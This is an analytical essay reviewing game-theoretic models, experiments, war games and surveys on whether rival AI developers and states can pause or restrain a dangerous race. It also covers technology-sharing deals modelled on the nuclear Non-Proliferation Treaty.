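In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic indicated they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with these remarks and examines what it would take for firms to stop without an enforceable agreement. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the risk disappears once both firms have stopped.

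If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped. A firm can stop at that point knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If the rival finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime, and the danger continues.

In one of their examples, the firms discount the future at 10% a year and racing brings a disaster after one year on average. (The model has no fixed unit of time, so the years are only illustrative.) Each firm gets 10 if both stop and 1.18 if both race forever. A firm that stops without its rival ever finding out gets 0.74. Stopping first beats racing forever only if the rival finds out within 15 years on average. If the news takes longer, racing forever is an equilibrium. Monitoring can be this slow only because the disaster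 is so likely and so harmful compared with what racing earns. A less dangerous race would need faster monitoring.

The outcome also depends on trust when each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms might stop at once or race forever. If it is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

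Surprisingly, faster monitoring can make things worse. If each firm in the example thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is willing to stop, the formulas give these results:

- If news takes two years on average, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.
- If news takes 15 months, only racing forever is.
- If news takes less than 10 months, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

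Two firms that plan to stop on an agreed date are each tempted to continue until they have proof that the other has stopped. Getting that proof sooner shortens the wait and makes it more tempting, so the plan collapses. Once proof comes quickly enough, stopping first is worthwhile even without a plan, because a willing rival will soon follow. Partial improvements in verification may therefore disappoint, at least when rivals hardly trust each other. With trust above about 17%, the same three steps would do no harm, because two-year monitoring would already be enough to rule out racing forever.

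### Knowing how strong the rival is

Monitoring can also reveal how capable a rival is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge was dangerous because a leader with a close competitor cut safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the result depends on the assumption that the fastest team always wins. Their own model lets the slower side win sometimes. State 1 wins with probability

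*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2 in *k*, a state wins 60% of the time if *m* = 2, 77% if *m* = 6 and 98% if *m* = 20.

States that discover a wide gap between themselves and a rival compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut safety to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, the harm from cutting safety outweighs the benefit of reduced competition only if *m*, which measures how decisive the race is, is above about 6. In less decisive races, disclosure makes a disaster less likely, because cutting safety improves the odds of winning only slightly. The warning that inspections could do harm by showing how close two countries are therefore applies mainly to decisive races.

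Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one and developers know how to turn resources into results. That describes AI if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods. If progress depends on ideas nobody has had yet, luck matters more and openness is safer. A country could face both situations in turn, since the path usually becomes clearer as a technology matures.

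Their account of the atomic bomb fits this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent far more to move faster. It carried out the first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues still had some fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

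Four other cases illustrate the effects of information:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile case is the most instructive. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly and learned only in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information would probably have slowed that race. The South African case is much weaker, because Emery-Xu and colleagues place it under small gaps but also write that South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were. They chose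 all four of their cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

The basic model counts only the winner's precautions. If the loser also runs dangerous tests along the way, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the overall risk grows. Each side's precautions still slow it down just as much, but they now protect against only part of the danger. Including the loser's risk seems realistic for AI, since a country can have a serious accident without winning the race.

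### When falling behind makes a race more dangerous

The size of the gap also affects whether a country waits until it understands a technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gain knowledge by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Greater power improves a state's odds of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

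The "laggard" in this model can wait or deploy a risky version now. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, and losing is *e* times as bad as a disaster. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d* and otherwise loses. Deploying is better than waiting if *e* is greater than *d*/(*w* + *d*). With a 20% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, *e* must be above 0.4. If the laggard is weaker and has only a 5% chance of winning, *e* must be above 0.8.

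Stafford and colleagues' full model gives a similar result. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard in this second case to a runner who can still win, but only by cheating.

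A leader that wants to reduce risk by keeping its rival behind should therefore ask how far behind it can keep the rival and how bad the rival thinks losing would be. Keeping a capable rival that dreads defeat just short of parity could be the most dangerous outcome. China, which trails by months, may well be such a rival if its government sees defeat as a disaster. If its government sees defeat as a setback it could bear, helping China catch up would increase the danger.

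Making a technology safer can also raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Just above 17%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. A safety improvement that lowered the chance from slightly above 17% to slightly below it would therefore make disaster more likely overall. Large enough improvements reduce the overall risk, and the improvement needed is smaller when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already taking the risk.

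In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress always favours restraint because it lets cautious firms grow faster. In Stafford and colleagues' example, safety research instead makes recklessness more attractive, because it makes the most powerful version less dangerous to deploy. Governments that fund safety research might therefore want to know which of these effects it will have.

### When sales pay for speed

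In Fudenberg and Koh's model, higher profits do not let a firm develop faster than its rival. In practice, sales pay for chips and engineers, so a lead in the market could turn into a lead in capability. Suppose each country's capability grows by 5% a year plus 10% times its market share, and market shares are proportional to capability. A country that starts with 60% of a two-country market would have about 65% after ten years. This feedback would make an early defection from an agreement more valuable, because the defector's lead would grow instead of staying constant.

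A preprint, *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), simulates this kind of feedback among five countries over 120 months. The United States reached the model's threshold for "domination" in all ten runs, China in nine, Germany in seven, and India and Russia in none.

These results are very little evidence about the countries themselves. The author assumed that the United States and China start with the highest capability and investment, followed by Germany, with India and Russia further behind. Market share explains only about 0.4 of the 1.9 percentage points by which American growth exceeds Russian growth in the first month, and the assumed difference in investment explains the rest. Several countries can "dominate" at once, because the threshold for domination is a fixed level of returns. The preprint also reports −16 simulations without domination, which the author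 attributes to a counting bug.

The equations have more serious problems. The text describes returns as growing with investment, but the formula makes them fall. The preprint states that countries may drop out of the race after heavy losses, but this cannot happen in its code, because returns stay at least 50 times as high as costs until a country dominates. The countries also follow fixed rules instead of choosing their best response, so the simulation is not really a game. Market-share feedback is a plausible reason to worry about falling behind, but this preprint does not help estimate how strong that feedback is.

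## Deals in which the leader shares technology and the laggard holds back

A leader that wants a rival to stop racing can offer it technology in return. The leader shares some of its discoveries and continues its own research, while the follower, or "laggard", stays out of the most dangerous line of work. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask when such a deal could hold with nobody to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. Stafford and Trager marked the paper preliminary and not for citation without permission, and no journal has published it since, so its computed results are less certain than its general argument.

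### Two states on one ladder

In the model, two states climb the same ladder of discoveries, and the leader starts *G* rungs ahead.

- In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν.
- Research also causes an accident with probability ϕ. Every accident costs both states λ.
- Each discovery is worth α per period. A state that alone knows it gets the full amount, and the two states split it once both know it.
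- Each discovery that moves the frontier forward has a probability θ of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gets τ in every later period, and the loser pays κ.
- The state that is ahead can pass on as much of its extra knowledge as it likes. Knowledge that it has already tested causes no accidents when the other state uses it.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays at *G*. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes or the laggard starts research, the deal ends for good and the race begins.

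One of Stafford and Trager's examples has ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9 and an expected accident cost, λϕ, of 0.25 for each period of research. Payoffs lose 5% of their value with each period of delay. Each discovery that the laggard gains is then worth 8.55 to it over all later periods, and the leader loses the same amount. If the laggard is too far behind to win, the model implies these averages per period:

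| | Race | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries the laggard gains | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Value of those discoveries | 3.42 | 3.08 |
| Laggard's research cost | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cost to each state of the laggard's accidents | 0.25 | 0 |
| Laggard's net gain | 2.17 | 3.08 |
| Leader's loss | 3.67 | 3.08 |

Both states prefer the deal to the race, since the laggard gains 0.91 per period and the leader gains 0.59. Together they gain 1.5, which is what they save when the laggard stops its own research. That research costs the laggard 1 and causes accidents that lower each state's payoff by 0.25.

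The leader may break the deal anyway. After each discovery, the deal requires it to share an older one, and it can avoid a loss of 8.55 by refusing. Refusing starts a race, which leaves the leader worse off than the deal would by 0.59 per period until transformative AI arrives, on average 25 periods later. These losses have a present value of only 6.4, so the leader refuses. The laggard foresees this, so the two states race even though both would have preferred the deal.

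### Neither too close nor too far behind

What happens when the laggard is very far behind depends on the near-term benefit of each discovery, α. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the model gives these results:

| Benefit per discovery, α | Outcome with a distant laggard |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | The laggard gives up without any help |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | The leader shares and the laggard holds back |
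| Above 0.5 | Both race |

The upper limit is twice the expected damage from an accident, 2λϕ. Above that limit, a leader that does not fear losing finds its discoveries too valuable to share.

At α = 0.9, only fear of losing can make the leader share, so the laggard has to be close enough to be a threat. But it must not be so close that it would rather try to win. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". When losing costs κ = 4 and winning brings τ = 1, they find:

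| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prefers to race | would share | race |
| 2 | would hold back | would share | deal |
| 3 or more | would hold back | prefers not to share | race |

If the harm from losing were only 1 instead of 4, the laggard would hold back at every gap, but the leader would never share. High stakes therefore make this kind of deal easier, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' game a bigger prize for being first made restraint harder. The leader is like Gallini's firm, which licenses its technology because it fears what a competitor might invent. A leader that widens the gap, for instance by restricting chip exports, could end up in a race it might have avoided by sharing.

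The model can't be used to judge whether the gap between the United States and China is in the right range, because its rungs do not correspond to months or benchmark scores. In the model, the leader is also certain to win. The laggard in the example accepts a loss of 4 in every period after the breakthrough, and Salib's prediction that China would reject permanent second place applies even more strongly to such a deal than to a mutual pause.

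The leader's own research doesn't slow down either. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, a firm that is behind always races, while the firm ahead pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. The models differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's, disaster comes from the most advanced system, so the leader has to stop, whereas in Stafford and Trager's, everyone who does research can cause accidents, so it helps if one state stops. Someone who mainly fears losing control of the most advanced system should expect little safety from the sharing deal beyond less pressure on the leader to cut corners.

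### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

Suppose the leader pays the laggard money to hold back but shares no technology. Each discovery by the leader then widens the gap. If the laggard would give up without payment once it was five rungs behind, the leader would stop paying at that point. A laggard four rungs behind knows that the next discovery will end its income, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying at four, which gives the laggard a reason to race at three. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. A single large payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race.

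Sharing knowledge keeps the gap between the two countries constant, so the laggard's threat to race remains equally credible in every period. The leader therefore has to keep sharing to stop the laggard from racing.

Cash payments sometimes persuade the laggard to hold back, including in some cases where sharing technology fails. If the leader makes a discovery in only 5% of periods, a laggard four rungs behind can expect 20 more periods of payments and may well hold back. If the leader makes one in 90% of periods, the laggard can expect payments for only about one more period. Sharing therefore has the advantage over cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. AI meets the first condition, but the breakthrough looks less likely to be far off now than it did in 2022.

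Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could also let the laggard use its technology through an online service without revealing how it works. This seems more like a cash payment than sharing knowledge, because the laggard learns little that would help it race again. The leader can also cut off access whenever it likes.

A promise to share the winnings has the same weakness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if the winner of a race to AGI has to share a large enough part of the prize, the incentive to deploy first disappears. But the winner would share the prize only after the race, when the loser can no longer threaten to resume it. An outside power would have to enforce the promise, and a country with a decisive advantage might not fear any outside power.

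### Secret research and hidden discoveries

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions, which they solve by computer.

In the first case, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It cannot openly use anything the leader has not yet shared, and an accident would reveal the cheating. For some parameter values the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader refuses to share from the start. The deal holds without monitoring of the laggard if transformative AI is probably many periods away or accidents are very likely or harmful, because the laggard then expects to lose more from secret research than it gains from the chance of winning.

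In the other extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries and so can't tell when the leader owes it one. The leader instead shares one discovery on a fixed schedule, which means bad luck can end the deal. If the leader makes a discovery in 40% of periods and has to share one every three periods, it has a 22% chance of finding nothing new between sharing dates. A leader that starts two rungs ahead can still share after two such intervals in a row, but after a third it has nothing left to share and appears to have cheated. The deal can still hold if discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable, and each is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

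Neither extension covers the situation two secretive governments would face, in which each hides its actions from the other. Stafford and Trager accept that real agreements will often need some way to detect at least large-scale cheating.

### What the nuclear treaty traded

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the spread of nuclear weapons. States without such weapons objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. Their objections mattered because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article III requires inspections but says they must not hamper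 economic development, and Article IV commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, the nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament, whereas the leader in Stafford and Trager's model makes no such promise.

They see the Goldilocks effect in this history. Some states were close enough to building a bomb to worry the superpowers, while most were far enough away to value help with nuclear power. The countries that did not hold back also fit the pattern. France and China had already tested bombs and kept them, and India, not far behind, never signed the treaty.

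But the NPT had two leaders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises an argument that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The Baruch Plan, an earlier American proposal for international control, failed because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance. The NPT is therefore a precedent for a deal that the United States and China jointly offer to all other countries. It is little guide to a deal in which one of them compensates the other for stopping.

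Relations between the United States and China do not yet suggest a joint offer. The two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Less than a week later, President Trump rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

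The link between help and restraint was also weaker than the model requires. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it shared technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to persuading other governments to join, and Swango's account partly supports them. But in their model a laggard that breaks its promise loses the technology, whereas most major suppliers did not make their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements until after India's nuclear explosion in 1974.

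About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have them. Protection by nuclear-armed allies explains part of this restraint. Stafford and Trager say that civilian nuclear help persuaded Egypt not to develop nuclear weapons and Ukraine not to keep them. But South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil dropped their weapons programmes years before joining, so the treaty's offer of help can hardly have been the main reason in those cases.

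In a troubling example, Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for reactor fuel and security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Once the warheads were gone, Ukraine had no comparable way to punish a broken promise, which is the same reason cash payments fail in the model.

### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

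Sharing also risks equipping the recipient to break the deal. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that even seemingly harmless help, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying research reactors, makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. His later book *Atomic Assistance* (summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative) discusses American help to Iran before 1979, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq. Yet the 2009 study also found, as Stafford and Trager point out, that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

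Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, however, concluded that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb. Such programmes attract monitoring that can uncover weapons work, and they give a country more to lose from sanctions. More than 15 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened, and only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) already had an energy programme when they began. That count is weak evidence by itself because it omits how many countries had energy programmes. But CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* quotes a finding that countries with an energy programme, defined as a power reactor in operation or under construction, are more than twice as likely as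 others to start a weapons programme in a given year.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be largely right because they measure different things. Fuhrmann looks at help from abroad, which transfers skills, while Miller looks at energy programmes, which also make a country dependent on its suppliers. A policy brief from the Belfer Center warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry is reducing the leverage the United States gains from this dependence.

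In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps its side of the deal because the knowledge it shares leaves the laggard able to race again. Iran's experience shows the danger of relying on such a threat. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, says Iran boasted of having everything it needed for a bomb while denying any intention to build one. He blames this bluffing for Iran's "grim fate". A leader that faces a credible threat to race can attack instead of sharing technology, but the model includes neither war nor sabotage.

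### A similar treaty for AI

Chips are the obvious AI equivalent of reactor fuel. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified how they regulate frontier AI. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use nuclear goods under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers. His proposal assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress. Better algorithms, or training spread across many smaller sites, would weaken the proposal.

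A deal in which the leader shares both chips and knowledge might hold better than one that relies on chips alone. The leader can stop delivering chips, which gives the laggard a reason to keep its promise to hold back. But a laggard that depends on those chips cannot easily race if the leader breaks its own promise. Knowledge protects the laggard better because the leader cannot take it back, though for the same reason it gives the leader less control.

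Sharing without conditions would undermine such a deal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that access to AI technology could persuade states behind the frontier to join a safety agreement. But governments have other reasons to offer access. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Trump administration officials want to promote American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. If the United States and China compete to supply the same countries, those countries can get the technology without promising anything in return, as some states outside the NPT once did.

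### One AI system with two owners

Countries could also own a powerful AI system jointly instead of dividing its discoveries. This idea resembles early plans for atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers the years from 1944 to 1951, when scientists and officials looked for a way to prevent a nuclear arms race while sharing the technology's benefits.

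Joint owners must agree on what the system should do, and they may disagree about facts as well as goals. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that disagreement about facts can make a deal more attractive to both sides. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

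No robot that gives Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights can do this. Critch and Russell prove that if no other policy is to be better for one owner without being worse for the other, the system must choose at each step the action that maximises

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

Here *w* is an owner's starting weight, *P* is the probability the owner originally assigned to what the system has since observed, and *E* is the benefit the owner expects from the action. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight becomes nine times his and she gets all of it. An owner whose predictions come true therefore gains influence. If both owners hold the same beliefs, the weights never change.

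Two countries might use this to settle a dispute about safety. Suppose one is 90% sure that tests will reveal serious dangers in their joint system and wants to go slowly, while the other is 90% sure that they won't and wants to go fast. With the same payoffs as for the cake, a compromise speed is worth 20 to each, and letting the test results decide the speed is worth 27. If each could get 22 by building its own system, it would reject the compromise but agree to let the test results decide. Critch and Russell fear that countries unable to agree on a joint policy will build separate systems and race, leaving less time to make either system safe.

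The extra value exists only in the owners' expectations, because they cannot both be 90% likely to be right. A neutral observer who thought the two test results equally likely would value the plan at 15 for each country, which is less than the compromise. So the plan could prevent a race but still be a poor way to run the system.

The losing country would also want to leave once the results were in, and Critch and Russell's argument holds only if it stays. Suppose it could still get 10 by withdrawing and building alone. The plan would then have to give it at least 10, for example by using the compromise speed half the time and the winner's preferred speed otherwise. The winner would get 25, and each country would expect 23.5 in advance, still more than the 22 from separate systems. If withdrawing were worth 14 to the loser, each country would expect 22.1, and joint ownership would be barely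 better than separate systems.

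## Experiments with people and simulation games

The models discussed so far mostly assume that each side works out its best move and makes it. Real players may not, so researchers have also studied how volunteers, policy experts and AI models behave in simulated races. The most relevant laboratory experiment builds on a model in which developers copy whoever earns more instead of planning ahead.

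### A race in which successful strategies spread

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a population of AI developers who race in pairs. Reaching the final prize, *B*, takes *W* rounds of safe development. Safe development costs *c* per round and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*. In each round, the two developers split a benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that probability. If no monitor ever catches unsafe developers, the average payoffs per round are:

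| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − *p*)[*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)] | (1 − *p*)[*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2] |

Another strategy starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another developer's and may switch to that developer's strategy. A switch is more likely the more the other developer earns, so profitable strategies spread.

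The type of game can depend on how close the prize is. The table below uses Han and colleagues' values of *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *B* = 10,000, with a setback risk of 60%.

| | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize near (*W* = 100) | 51 | 61 | 31 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Prize far (*W* = 1,000,000) | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Stag hunt |

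When the prize is near, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here. But safe strategies are more likely to spread than unsafe ones only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Han and colleagues recommend regulation between those values, where unsafe development takes over even though everyone would earn more by being safe. This range grows with the number of developers, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the others.

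They find that developers can be too cautious when the prize is far away, so governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking. This conclusion partly depends on a questionable step in their payoff formula. Suppose the risk of a setback is 40%, so that two unsafe developers average 1.2 per round and two safe ones 1.0. A copier that meets an unsafe rival is unsafe in every round but the first. Yet the formula gives the copier 2.0 and the rival 1.2, because it applies the risk only to the rival. If both bore the risk, copiers would do better than unsafe developers only when it was above 50%, which is also where safety becomes better for everyone. The conclusion still holds if monitors often catch unsafe developers, since safe ones then collect the whole benefit for that round.

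Han and colleagues also count only the developers' earnings as social welfare. When they let a setback hurt others, it hurts only the other racers. A government should therefore want more safety than these thresholds imply, as with Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

### Volunteers in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had paid volunteers play a version of this race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing against an anonymous partner. In every round, both simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development, then saw each other's choice, earnings, position and accumulated risk.

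A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 units, and tied players won 50 each. Players received a fixed payment of £2, plus £2 for every 100 units. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

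Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who made unsafe choices in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

| Maximum risk | Expected units each, both always safe | Expected units each, both always unsafe | Equilibrium prediction | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
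|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | always unsafe | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | always unsafe | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | always safe | 56.4% |

The predictions come from comparing four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, starting safe and then copying the partner, and starting unsafe and then copying the partner. Behaviour was far from the prediction in every group. In the two lower-risk groups, players chose the safe option more than a third of the time, although the equilibrium has no safe choices. In the 90% group, they chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even though two players who always did so could expect to earn only about 14 pence each from the race. In the main comparison that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should have turned unsafe play into safe play, but it made no measurable difference.

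Players in the 10% group chose unsafe development more often, but this is weak evidence that they were responding to the lower risk. The researchers added that group after seeing how the first volunteers behaved, and the groups differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 43% of the 90% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in an analysis that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk and allows for partners influencing each other.

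The prediction for the 90% group also depends on the rule that only winners face a setback. Against an always-unsafe partner, a player who plays safe once and unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind, loses the race and keeps about 17 units. Playing unsafe from the start would earn only 6.8. A country cannot escape a shared catastrophe by coming second, so the experiment provides little evidence about the harm central to Abraham and colleagues' model or Fudenberg and Koh's.

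### Copying a rival and falling behind

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the partner's previous move. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the partner had just been unsafe, enough to raise a 45% chance to 65%. In another analysis, which lets each pair have its own level of unsafe play, the estimate falls by more than half and is only borderline significant (*p* = 0.057). Some influence between partners still seems likely, because they were strangers matched at random and had little other reason to behave alike. But it may have built up over several rounds instead of coming from the latest move.

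The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each extra step of a lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafely, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to models such as Stafford and colleagues', in which a country may gamble because it is behind. The results on copying and falling behind are also exploratory, since the researchers looked for them after their registered predictions had failed.

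Willingness to take risks did not explain the choices either. Before the race, each volunteer picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss for either 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted an imitation model with the same four strategies. It reproduces the higher level of unsafe play in the 10% group and the small difference between the other two. But in the best fit, players respond very weakly to earnings. If another strategy earned 20 units more, a player comparing the two would have only a 55% chance of switching, against 50% for a coin toss. Conditional strategies plus a lot of noise are therefore consistent with the averages, but many other sets of strategies would presumably fit three averages too.

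If governments behave like these volunteers, a country may copy the recklessness or restraint it sees in its rival. That is a plausible reason to invest in monitoring. However, the volunteers could not negotiate, sign an agreement or inspect each other, and they had only a few pounds at stake. A government has advisers and more time to think, but it must also satisfy voters and generals, so it is hard to know whether it would cooperate more or less than the volunteers did.

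### War games

Tabletop exercises can bring in people who know how governments work, though they measure behaviour much less precisely. In Intelligence Rising, four or more teams play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, in a race towards advanced AI. Its designers want both to explore possible futures and to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so players who conclude that racing is dangerous may have learned what the designers already believed. Facilitators also guide play, so sessions can differ for reasons unrelated to the players' choices.

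*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. The players advise the American president after receiving intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Belief in a first-mover advantage also led players to favour a more aggressive response, even one that would have to bypass the government's usual procedures. These results fit the single-decision models of mutual restraint, and also suggest that people with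 the same information can think they are in different games.

But the exercise cannot show whether two countries would cooperate, because all the players are on the American side and China's decision is scripted. Someone playing the national security adviser also guided the players' discussion of options that their staffs had prepared, so they would have been less likely to choose an option that nobody had proposed.

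RAND had run such exercises 52 times across nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Rich Girven, with more than 1,400 hours of participation in total. Each run lasted two hours, which implies about 13 players at a time. Girven says the exercises are meant to prepare decision-makers, not to predict what they will do. To turn them into an experiment, RAND would need to assign players at random to versions that differed in one respect, such as how soon China was expected to reach AGI.

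### What Americans tell pollsters

Surveys reach far more people, but they measure what the public would support, not what governments do. A Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), found that 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them. So at least some of the public, like the volunteers in the laboratory, would match a rival.

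Questions about regulation give a different impression. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Yet RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports broad support for staying ahead. These answers are compatible if people value the lead but value safety more. The answers may also depend on the wording, since a rival's weapons are a more immediate threat than its success in the AI market.

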